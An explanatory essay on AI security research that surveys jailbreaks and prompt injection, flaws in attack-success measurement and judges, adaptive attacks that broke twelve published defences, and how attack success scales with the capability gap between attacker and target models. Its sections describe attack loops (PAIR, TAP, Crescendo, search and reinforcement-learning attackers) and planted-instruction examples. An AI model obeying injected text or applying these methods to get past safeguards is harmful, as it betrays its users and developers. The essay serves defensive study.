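# Scaling AI security research: automated attack tools, skilled researchers and computing power

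## What AI security research does and what keeping pace would require

AI security research is the study of how people can make AI systems break their rules or obey an attacker, and how developers can prevent this. Much of the work is red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws before someone hostile does. In automated red-teaming, software does part of this work. Usually another AI model writes an attack, looks at how the system under attack (the target) responds, and tries again. AI systems are gaining abilities and new uses quickly, and testing may not be able to grow as fast.

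### Targets and attacks

The simplest target is a chat model, a language model that answers a user's messages. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, and many add filters, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. None of these layers is reliable alone, so the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) discusses them as "defence-in-depth". An agent is a model with tools that let it search the web, read email, edit files or book appointments. Attackers have more ways to attack an agent because it takes in text that its user never wrote, and they have more to gain because it can act.

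A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to give help its developer has forbidden. Suppose a school's homework assistant must never give finished answers, and a pupil gets one by asking for a play scene in which a teacher reads the solution aloud. The pupil is the attacker, and no one else is involved.

In a prompt injection, the user is normally the victim. The attacker plants instructions in something the AI system will read, such as a web page or an email, and the system wrongly follows them. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) gives a harmless example. A user asks an agent to book a tutoring session, and the agent also has tools for health records. The booking tool's reply should contain only a confirmation, but an attacker has added text to it, and the agent next records blood-pressure and pulse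 readings that the user never mentioned.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced this attack under the name "indirect prompt injection". They explained that a model connected to outside sources has no firm line between data and instructions, since both reach it as text. Usage of the term "prompt injection" still varies, so figures from different laboratories do not always describe the same thing. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, a paper from OpenAI, also count a user's message that overrides the developer's instructions as "direct" prompt injection, which would cover the pupil with the play.

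### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers usually summarize a test with one number, the attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which an attack achieves its goal within a stated number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is a little misleading, because the rate counts goals rather than attacks. If a tester tries 100 forbidden requests 50 times each and succeeds at least once on 80 of them, the rate is 80%, even if nearly all of the 5,000 attempts failed.

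Repeated attempts can account for most of an attack's measured success. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of p = 1%, where the chance rises to about 60% over 90 attempts without any improvement in the attack. This effect has distorted published comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues describe one in which a new method scored 89% and an older one 31% against the same model, but the new method could pick the best of 392 responses to each request, while the older one got a single response. They also sent undisguised requests to Llama 2, an open model from Meta, 50 times each with the randomness turned up, and this scored 83%. The best of 17 purpose-built jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored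 88% on the same model, though under a different judge.

An attacker's success rate also depends on its access to the model. White-box access lets an attacker inspect the model's weights and gradients, while black-box access reveals only inputs and outputs. When Kurakin and colleagues gave the attacker an intermediate level of access by letting it read the target's written reasoning, the success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 27% to 39% within 150 attempts.

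Each attack then needs a judge to decide whether it succeeded, which may be a person, a list of phrases or another model. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates forbidden requests into languages with little training data. It scored 96.0% under a judge that looks only for stock refusal phrases, and 2.7% under a model that also rates how specific and convincing the answer is. They read 50 final replies from one target and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

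Even an accurate judge can bias the measured success rate of attacks. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is on average TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right in 80% of cases on both. Its errors are mostly missed successes on one system and mostly false successes on the other, so the measured rates are 46% and 60%. A reader would wrongly conclude that the second system is less safe.

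### Capabilities, safeguards and software flaws

People often confuse safeguard testing with capability evaluation. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get that help once the developer has tried to prevent it. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers' safety frameworks commonly call for a capability evaluation before safeguards are applied and an analysis of the remaining risk, often informed by red-teaming, afterwards. A good result on one test reveals little about the other, because a weak model may be harmless without safeguards, while a very capable one may be safe to release only as long as its safeguards hold. If jailbreaks also damaged a model's abilities, a capability evaluation would be a poorer guide to what an attacker could get from it, but *Jailbroken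 Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), which used 28 jailbreaks, found that frontier models keep their abilities when jailbroken.

The other neighbouring field uses AI models to find flaws in conventional software. The skills needed to attack AI models and to find software flaws seem related. Kurakin and colleagues compared five models as prompt-injection attackers and found that the strongest, Gemini 4 Argon, also had by far the highest score on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting flaws in source code. But five models is a small sample, and the researchers leave the link for future work. The question of whether security research keeps pace with AI is about safeguards, and software flaws are only marginally relevant to it.

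### From crowdworkers to trained attackers

In the early 2020s the search for harmful replies was mostly manual. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, report that the AI company Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers to provoke its models in conversation, and collected 38,961 attacks. Earlier that year Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had automated the process. One language model wrote questions, the target answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive answers. Half a million questions produced 18,444 such answers, a rate of 3.7%. When Perez and colleagues trained the question-writer by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that achieve a goal, the rate passed 40%. But 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because the question-writer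 kept repeating one successful trick. This repetition illustrates why they offered the method as a complement to manual testing.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) began a different line of attack. It used gradients, which indicate how a change to the input would change a model's output, to search automatically for a string of text that weakens refusals when added to a request. The search needed white-box access, so the researchers ran it on open models. The strings then worked on closed models too, up to 84% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude. By mid-2025 fixed lists of injected text had largely stopped working on leading models, and researchers moved to adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defence they face. The attackers of 2026 are fairly large AI systems. OpenAI trained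 GPT-Red by having it compete with the models it attacks, research agents such as Claudini write new attack algorithms, and the Google DeepMind system runs sixteen agents in eight teams that share notes and check a leaderboard as they search.

### Five conditions for keeping pace

Testing would keep pace with AI systems if five things stayed true as the systems grew:

1. Stronger models give testers stronger attackers.
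2. Added computing power buys findings faster than the ways to attack a system multiply.
3. Findings become lasting robustness.
4. Testers have access, time and computing power comparable to a determined attacker's.
5. Enough skilled people remain for the work that nobody has automated.

Any one of these requirements could go unmet even if the others are met. For example, a laboratory with an excellent automated attack tool gains little if none of the resulting fixes carry over to its next model.

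There is fairly direct evidence that stronger models make better attackers. Kurakin and colleagues set four Gemini models to attack seven targets. On average, the targets withstood 150 attempts in 42.1% of scenarios against the weakest attacker and in 23.1% against the strongest, Gemini 4 Argon. The second-weakest attacker did no better on average than the weakest. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models attack better, across more than 600 pairings, but that success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. In Kurakin and colleagues' main DeepMind runs, the three weaker Gemini models never broke Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts, while Argon succeeded against itself in 13% of scenarios. A tester may thus need an attacker as strong as the target, and before a release perhaps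 only the developer has one. Ordinary models also tend to refuse such work. Panfilov and colleagues had to retrain 22 models to remove their refusals, which was possible because the weights were open.

Computing power can produce security findings very cheaply, so a larger budget can produce many more. The research organisation FAR.AI took 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and had software combine them. In July 2026 it tried 1,000 random combinations on four leading models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, at about $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five dangerous fields.

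However, the same 67 blocks allow more than 100 million valid combinations, and the set leaves out every attack that adapts to its target. Many combinations almost certainly exploit the same weakness, so nobody needs to try them all. The growth in possible attacks is harder to deal with, because each new tool an agent can use adds another carrier for injected instructions. Greshake and colleagues were already listing web pages, emails, imported code and images as carriers in 2023, when agents could do far less. There is no obvious way to count these openings, so it is difficult to tell whether researchers are finding them as fast as they appear.

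The evidence for lasting robustness comes from recent models. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and Wallace and colleagues report that it resists attacks better than its predecessors, including kinds of attack that were not in its training. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol or in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But Bengio and colleagues describe a "cat and mouse" pattern in which developers need examples of a failure to train against it, so they fix what someone has found and attackers look elsewhere. Fixes can also be partial. The universal jailbreaks for biology that FAR.AI's experts had found in Grok 4.3 were gone in Grok 4.5, but the other four fields had as many as before or more.

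Image recognition offers a discouraging precedent. Zou and colleagues noted that after years of research, attacks on image models still worked, and that developers almost never used the best defences because these were slow, reduced accuracy and stopped only narrow kinds of attack. Good results against old attacks can also be misleading. Fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from a public competition work on recent Gemini models, yet Kurakin and colleagues broke Gemini 4 Argon in 34% of their scenarios within 320 attempts. Their test was in some ways easier on the attacker, because the injected actions were harmless, which gave the model less reason to refuse them, and the defences outside the model were switched off.

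Testers inside a company can have more access, time and computing power than any attacker. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with roughly as much computing power as it used for reinforcement learning on its recent production models, and during training it sometimes gave GPT-Red the target's complete record of actions after an attack. Outsiders are much worse placed. Bengio and colleagues describe external checks on whether developers follow their own safety frameworks as limited so far, with little public information and no standard audits. Outsiders also cannot easily borrow tools, because most teams withhold their attack code for fear of misuse. Kurakin and colleagues could find only one reproducible open attacker, which broke 2 of 80 scenarios; a version of their own broke 6, with at most 25 queries each.

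Time may be the hardest resource to match, because a test ends and an attacker can keep asking. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 50 harmful requests in plain words. With one answer per request, none of their three judges scored any answer as a success. With 100 answers per request, the judge that rates specificity and conviction scored at least one answer as a success for half of the requests. Llama 2 is old and small, and some of the answers were incoherent, but anyone with a short script could repeat a request that many times.

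The last condition concerns people. A few experts can achieve a great deal. About 50 of Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers produced some 80% of the attacks. When FAR.AI's specialists chose the combinations themselves, they found 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in 500 attempts, far more than random search had found in 1,000. The field may therefore not need many experts, but losing even a handful would hurt it.

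Perhaps machines will take over this work as well. Timm and colleagues found that their experts mostly exploited further the weaknesses that random search had already found, and Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human attackers will become less effective as models surpass them in skill. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may still find scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss. Someone also has to check that a test measures what it is supposed to measure, which can be slow and unglamorous. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten "harmful" requests on political activities in one published test and judged that answering them would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case.

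## Twelve defences retested by stronger attackers

The easiest way for developers to test a defence is to use attacks that others have already published. Researchers call this a static test, because the attacks stay the same whatever the defence does. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. In the retest, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

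### Why static tests flatter a defence

Developers usually know the listed attacks, or similar ones, when they design a defence, and some train on them directly. A good score may then show only that the defence works against those attacks. A little overfitting of this kind is tolerable in most of machine learning, because a model that has partly memorised its examples is still partly useful. But an attacker looks for attacks that aren't on the list, and can take their time because the defence is already finished.

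Research on image classifiers had the same problem for about a decade. Tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and leading conferences kept accepting defences against such changes that other researchers then broke with variants of simple, known attacks. This was still happening in 2024, when Carlini (2024), in *yet another broken defense*, described a defence accepted at one of the top computer security conferences. He changed one line of its evaluation code, and the defended model's accuracy fell to 0%. The defence's designers then added a new component, and he broke that by changing one line too.

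Nasr and colleagues think that testing of language-model defences is now worse than testing of image defences was ten years ago. Many papers reuse a fixed list of attacks, and others run a general-purpose attack algorithm without adapting it to the defence. This is partly because automated attacks on language models need a lot of computation. With images, an algorithm that needs little computation finds attacks better than any person can. The gradient attack on language models that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 makes 256,000 queries (512 at each of 500 steps) to tune about 20 tokens (word fragments), and skilled people routinely outdo it.

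### Propose, score, select, update

All the attacks in the retest repeat four steps. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores each by how close it brought the target to the attacker's goal, selects the most promising, and updates how it proposes the next batch. The retest used four versions of this loop.

The gradient version reuses the 2023 attack, which replaces tokens step by step and keeps the best replacements. Nasr and colleagues used it on only one defence and consider it unreliable, because small wording changes shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, who also worked on the retest, reached a similar conclusion in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Against a small open model, Qwen3-4B, their black-box search succeeded in 45.2% of trials and the gradient method in 24.1%. Replacing tokens at random worked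 about as well as following the gradient.

The reinforcement-learning version uses a language model without safety training as the attacker. In each session, the model has five rounds to write a candidate attack, receive the target's reply and a score, and try again. It runs 32 sessions on each case, and training then adjusts its weights to favour the highest-scoring attempts.

Search improves a pool of texts without changing the attacker's weights. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received a sample of past attempts with their results and wrote eight new variants at a time. A program kept the best candidates of different lengths and kinds so the pool did not fill with copies of one trick. Nearly all early attempts fail, so recording only success or failure would have been almost useless as a score. A second model therefore graded each attempt from 1 to 10 and explained the grade. The search ran for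 at most 800 queries.

People follow the same loop by hand. They write something, watch what the agent does, keep what nearly worked and revise it.

### What happened to the defences

The twelve defences fall into four types. Three add protective wording to the prompt. Three train the model on examples of attacks. Four put a separate filter before or after the model. The last two hide information from the attacker and check for signs that an injection has disturbed it. One of these, MELON, runs an agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, the instruction for them probably came from the outside text.

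The main test for prompt injection was AgentDojo, which simulates workplaces where an agent handles email, travel bookings or team chat and some of what it reads contains planted instructions. The table gives results, in per cent, for seven defences that a developer can add to an existing model. The first three columns of figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the last is for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini.

| Added defence | Type | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Search succeeds, GPT-5 Mini |
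| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 74 | 30 | 100 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 75 | 28 | 99 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | 73 | 21 | 95 | 69 |
| Protect AI | Filter | 39 | 15 | 90 | 81 |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 72 | 26 | 94 | 75 |
| Model Armor | Filter | 59 | 28 | 90 | 56 |
| MELON | Hidden information | 58 | 0 | 89 | 71 |
| PIGuard | Filter | 39 | 0 | 71 | 49 |

The other five defences did no better. Reinforcement learning broke the jailbreak defences RPO and Circuit Breakers in 98% and 100% of cases respectively, and the prompt-injection defence StruQ in every case. It also got past Data Sentinel every time, and the hijacked model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. A search-based attack broke the fifth, Meta-SecAlign.

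The headline figure of "above 90%" depends a good deal on the underlying model. On GPT-5 Mini, no combination exceeded 81%. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would break it too, but they did not test this. Still, GPT-5 Mini is probably the best illustration of their argument. The fixed attack never worked on it, with or without an added defence, so it would have scored perfectly on a static test, but search broke the undefended model in three quarters of scenarios.

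In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to prefer answers that ignored stray instructions inserted into the data it was reading. The success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks fell from 14.7% to 1.9%, and the model completed more ordinary tasks than before. The retest's search still succeeded against the trained model in 96% of scenarios. Where the search succeeded, it needed a median of 37 queries against the trained model and 14 against the original Llama, so the training made the attack take more effort, though still very little. Chen and colleagues now acknowledge in their paper that the model "remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks".

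PIGuard resisted attacks best, though they still succeeded 71% of the time. It also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%, and a filter that blocks this much will stop some attacks by accident. Nasr and colleagues doubted that it would stay as resistant if tuned to raise fewer false alarms. A later test by He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, supports that doubt. With Qwen3-4B, PIGuard did not reduce the share of ordinary tasks completed, and adaptive attacks succeeded 33.8% of the time with the filter and 32.1% without it.

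### A crowd against one algorithm

More than 500 people took part in the human version of the attack, an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but did not know which defence it had, if any. Shorter attacks scored more points, which encouraged people to keep refining attacks that already worked.

The competition and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. People broke all 29, and the search broke 69% of them. Nasr and colleagues conclude that human attackers are still needed, but they compare a crowd with a single run of an algorithm. A scenario counted as broken if any one of up to a few hundred people, trying independently, broke it, while the search had one run per scenario, with no restarts. If each run had an independent 69% chance of success in every scenario, three runs would break 97%. The real gain would be smaller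 because some scenarios are harder than others, but extra runs could still close much of the gap.

Comparing the search with individuals is fairer, but only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two participants. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others. On this evidence, the search was about as good as one strong competitor, but it is unclear whether the crowd won through human ingenuity or the number of attempts. Later competitions and OpenAI's tests of GPT-Red compare people and machines more directly.

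### Judges that can be fooled

An attacker that optimises for a score will also find mistakes in the scoring. In the test of StruQ, the attacker had to make the model produce a particular phrase. It found that repeating a string many times made the model likely to echo it, which earned a high score but revealed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. AgentDojo is less exposed to this problem than most tests, because a program checks whether the attack had its intended effect, such as sending an email or deleting a file. But even those checks sometimes failed in the competition, and human referees had to settle appeals.

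A language model acting as judge is easier to fool, and it can make large errors even when nobody is trying to fool it. Hofer and colleagues compared a judge based on GPT-5 Mini with AgentDojo's own checks. On attacks against Qwen3-4B, the judge caught every real success, but only 52.3% of the successes it reported were real. It often counted actions that the agent intended but never managed to carry out. Other judges miss harmful answers. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares several judges with human verdicts on 596 answers. A classifier built for the task recognised 97% of the harmful answers, while three general-purpose models recognised between 6% and 65%. However, researchers with access to the classifier's weights got it to pass 21 of 30 harmful answers that it had confidently caught before.

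Judges' errors have also reversed rankings in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an experiment in which a rule-based judge put attack success at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT judge put it at 64% and 36%, so the two judges ranked the two models' safety in opposite orders. In an example from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), one attack draws many answers and counts any that the judge flags as a success. It had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after correcting for false alarms.

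### What a failed attack can prove

One verified success shows that an attacker can break a defence, but a failure may only mean that the attack was weak. The search first broke MELON on Llama 3.3 70B in 76% of scenarios without any information about how the defence worked, which might have passed for partial robustness. The rate rose to 95% when the researchers gave the attacker a full description of the defence. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can only "*fail to prove that the defense is broken*". That result is useful only if the testers tried hard.

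An attack can also fail because the target model is not capable enough to carry out the attacker's instructions. In one check reported in *DefenseComposer* (2026), a small Llama model with no defence had an attack success rate of 0%, but it also completed only 2 of 40 harmless tasks because it could rarely produce a valid tool call.

### How strong an attacker is realistic?

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with large computing resources because they wanted to know whether the defences work, rather than how much computing power it takes to break them. A developer could fairly object that few real attackers have such resources, but security researchers have long assumed that the attacker knows the system and has ample computing power. Encryption does rely on being hard to compute, but breaking good encryption would take more computation than anyone has. A defence that a cluster of rented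 processors can break in a day is not secure in that sense.

I would put the weight of the objection elsewhere, since the search needed little computing power.

The median successful search took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. The search had more feedback than a real attacker might get. It always had access to what the agent did, and when it attacked a filter, it also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. Someone who plants text on a web page may never learn what happened to it. Such an attacker could practise on a private account first, but would probably need access to the same model. In tests by Hofer and colleagues, fewer than 2% of gradient attacks that worked on Qwen3-4B also worked on GPT-5. A weak defence may therefore still be worth having against casual attackers, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge for filters.

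### Defences tested this way in 2026

Some researchers have since adopted the stricter standard. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the attacker knows each defence's prompts and decision rules and refines its attacks separately for each one. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains an attacker against each target.

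He and colleagues report the most encouraging result for a trained defence. They trained two small models to check, before each tool call, whether the call follows from the user's request, which the attacker cannot change. Most earlier defences check whether incoming text looks like an attack, and an attacker can always reword that text. They then ran six adaptive attacks, including a version of the retest's search, on 40 cases each. The attacks succeeded 7 times in 240 (2.92%) on one model and 9 times (3.75%) on the other, compared with 77 and 34 times without the defence.

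Those last two numbers are also a reason for caution. He and colleagues had picked cases in which the undefended models were vulnerable, yet most of the attacks failed on them. Their version of the search broke undefended Qwen3-4B in 57.5% of cases, whereas the original had broken undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B in every scenario. Either their version was weaker or the small models were not capable enough to carry out some of the attacks. In some of the cases where the defence still failed, the defended model's reasoning described an instruction as untrustworthy, but the model then followed it.

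Defences that do not rely on the model's judgement may be harder to break. Nasr and colleagues left out systems such as CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any outside text. Injected text cannot change the plan, so most of their attacks would have been certain to fail, but this approach suits only some tasks. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) warn that defences in this broad family have mostly faced static tests, as the twelve had. They tested Progent, which checks every tool call against a set of permissions. Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. However, they used only one handwritten attack template on one small model, and they say a stronger attack might still work.

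In a larger test, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an adaptive attacker to try to extract secrets from models under nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. However, code can easily search for a known secret but would struggle to recognise a harmful but plausible email.

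Adaptive tests also go out of date. Kurakin and colleagues think earlier attacks like those in the retest have mostly stopped working against current models. Their version broke only 6 of 80 scenarios when it used the open model GLM-5.3 to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash on AgentDojo, with Google's external defences switched on. In their own, more lenient test, GLM-5.3 broke the same model about 89% of the time within 150 queries. They did not test how much each difference between the two set-ups contributed to the gap in results.

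## How attack success depends on the capability gap

An adaptive test is only as good as its attacker, and the usual automated attacker is now a language model. In a study released in May 2025 and revised in February 2026, Panfilov and colleagues measured how much attack success depends on the general ability of the attacker and the target. They wanted to know how human testers would fare once models are more capable than people.

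### Models that talk other models round

The study covers more than 600 attacker-target pairs. Twenty-two open models served as both attackers and targets, and seven closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic served only as targets. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of the first 50 requests in HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests. A pair's result is the share of those requests on which the attacker succeeded, using the attack method that worked best for that pair.

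All four methods use ordinary, persuasive language, as a human attacker would. For example, the target might be the homework assistant that must never give finished answers. In PAIR, an iterative attack, the attacking model places its request in a made-up setting, reads the refusal and a judge's score, and rewrites the request. It makes five separate runs of five rounds each. In TAP, a tree search, the attacker writes seven versions of the request, keeps the two that came closest to succeeding, writes three new versions of each, and repeats, so it spends few attempts on unpromising approaches.

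Crescendo spreads the attack over a conversation, opening with innocent questions and moving towards the goal in small steps. If the target refuses a message, the attacker deletes it and tries another. PAP uses no feedback and frames the request using 25 persuasion strategies drawn at random from a list of 40. TAP did best overall, though PAP and Crescendo sometimes outperformed it against well-protected targets.

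Because the attackers had been retrained not to refuse, many of them answered the harmful request themselves instead of trying to get the target to answer it. Panfilov and colleagues reduced this with further training on ordinary instructions, and checked that no attacker's score on their main measure of ability had changed by more than four percentage points.

### The formula

That measure is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) introduced it as a harder successor to an earlier exam, with more questions that need reasoning and ten answer choices per question instead of four. Guessing therefore scores about 0.10, and answering every question correctly scores 1.

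Simply subtracting one score from another would treat a rise from 0.20 to 0.30 as equal to a rise from 0.89 to 0.99, although the second removes nearly all of a model's remaining errors. Panfilov and colleagues therefore convert each score p with the logit function, the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 0.5 becomes 0, and scores near 0 or 1 spread out towards minus or plus infinity. On this scale the rise from 0.89 to 0.99 is nearly five times as large as the rise from 0.20 to 0.30. The capability gap is the difference between the two converted scores:

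gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

A positive gap means that the attacker is the more capable model. For each target, the researchers then fitted a straight line through the results of all its attackers, with the success rate converted in the same way. Converted back to percentages, the line becomes an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Their median line, which leaves out four targets that fitted poorly, is:

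logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

To forecast how often human attackers will succeed, Panfilov and colleagues assume an attacker with a score of 0.898. The attacker's odds are 0.898 / 0.102 = 8.80, with a logarithm of 2.175. A target that scores 0.80 has odds of 4, with a logarithm of 1.386, so the gap is 2.175 − 1.386 = 0.789. Multiplying the gap by 1.73 gives 1.365, and subtracting 0.79 leaves 0.575. Converting this back gives a predicted success rate of 1 / (1 + e^−0.575) = 0.64. The table repeats the calculation for a target equal to the attacker and for a stronger one.

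| Target's score | Logit of the score | Gap | 1.73 × gap − 0.79 | Predicted success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 1.386 | 0.789 | 0.575 | 64% |
| 0.898 | 2.175 | 0 | −0.790 | 31% |
| 0.95 | 2.944 | −0.769 | −2.121 | 11% |

Some of what this forecast describes has already happened. Vals AI's *MMLU Pro leaderboard* (2026) listed at least seven models above 0.898 on 1 September, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first at 0.924. The line predicts that a human attacker would have a 21% success rate against that model.

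### What makes a strong attacker

An attacker's average success across all targets rises almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score, with a rank correlation above 0.84. Better models were also better attackers on a second list of requests, ClearHarm, which covers only plainly dangerous ones, though success rates there were consistently higher.

Scores in the social-science parts of the exam, such as psychology, predicted attack success better than scores in mathematics or physics. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that good attackers draw on some understanding of how people think and are persuaded. This correlation is fairly weak evidence for the idea, since models that do well in one subject tend to do well in all of them and a multiple-choice exam doesn't test persuasion. Still, it suggests that developers who check a new model only for dangerous technical knowledge could miss part of what makes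 it useful to an attacker.

A better judge did not produce better attacks. The researchers ran PAIR with two fixed attackers and varied the judge, the model that scored each attempt. Stronger judges were better at picking the most promising attempt, which helps an attacker who can submit only one. But attack success hardly changed when all 25 attempts counted. A tester with a limited budget should therefore spend it on the attacker and sort the results afterwards.

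Besides general ability, attack success depends on whether the attacking model stays in role, which exam scores do little to predict. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, gave four reasoning models the same instructions and let each hold ten-turn conversations with nine targets about 70 harmful requests. DeepSeek-R1 got a fully harmful answer from at least one target on 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on 13%. Qwen3 kept announcing its tactics to the target, and sometimes it got confused about its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Nobody had retrained these models to remove their refusals, and even DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew once it noticed that it had succeeded.

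Training can also make an attacker much stronger than its score implies. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated, describes attackers with only a billion parameters that learned through reinforcement learning to jailbreak much larger models. In *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) keep training the attacker during the attack, separately for each harmful request. With 120 attempts per request, this method succeeded 72.4% of the time on average, compared with 55.9% for plain repeated sampling.

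Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their formula would miss such jumps, because it assumes that exam scores measure attacking skill. They reply that attackers trained against one target often do badly against newer ones. That fairly described the attackers available in early 2025, but OpenAI's GPT-Red is harder to reconcile with the formula, because Wallace and colleagues trained it against a range of targets at much greater expense.

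Attack success also depends on the software around the attacking model. *AgenticRed* (2026) used an evolutionary search to design whole attack systems, testing them only on small models such as Llama 2 7B and Qwen3-8B. Without further adjustment, the resulting system succeeded on every HarmBench request against several much more capable models, including GPT-5.1. Panfilov and colleagues found a milder version of this effect. Stronger attack methods shifted their whole curve, so attackers could succeed across a larger gap. The curve is based on four attack methods, and a new method could shift it again.

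### How far to trust the human forecast

The forecast's arithmetic is correct, but the median line it uses is less certain. In an appendix, Panfilov and colleagues list separate fits for 27 of the targets, four of which the forecast also omits. Of the other 23 fits, 19 have a positive constant, which means that an attacker beats an equally capable target more than half the time. The median constant across the 23 is 1.23, compared with −0.79 for the median line. For OpenAI's o3, for example, the fit implies that an equally capable attacker succeeds 67% of the time, compared with 31% on the median line.

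The appendix table seems to use two attack methods, while the main analysis uses four, but adding methods can only raise a pair's best result. A misprinted minus sign might explain much of the difference. If the value should be +0.79, the three predictions in the worked example would be 90%, 69% and 37%. Human success would still fall as targets improved, but people would remain useful attackers for much longer.

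The steepness of the decline is also uncertain, because it depends on how much the measure of the gap spreads out scores near the top of the scale. The researchers tried four definitions of the gap. The logarithm of the ratio of the two scores fitted the data marginally better than the logit did, explaining 66% of the variation on average against 64%. They chose the logit because they expect it to work better for future models near the top of the scale, which is reasonable but untested.

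The choice between the logit gap and the log ratio makes little difference for most of the models in the study, but it matters much more for the forecast about human attackers. Between scores of 0.898 and 0.95, the logit gap is −0.769 and the log ratio is −0.056. As the target improves from 0.898 to 0.95, the published line, which uses the logit gap, has attack success falling from 31% to 11%. Under the log ratio, success would fall only to about 25%, even if the slope were three times as steep. The data cannot show which measure is right at these scores, since the best attacker in the study scored 0.62.

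I think the most serious difficulty is that each line describes one target facing many attackers, so its slope shows how attack success changes as the attacker improves. The human forecast depends instead on how success changes when the attacker stays the same and the target improves. The formula assumes these two effects are equal and opposite, but they may not be.

Panfilov and colleagues also found that the best success rate any attacker achieved against a target falls as the target's score rises. A curve fitted to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models predicted the results for closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI quite well. But more capable models have usually also had more safety training, so it is hard to tell whether capability or safety training protects them.

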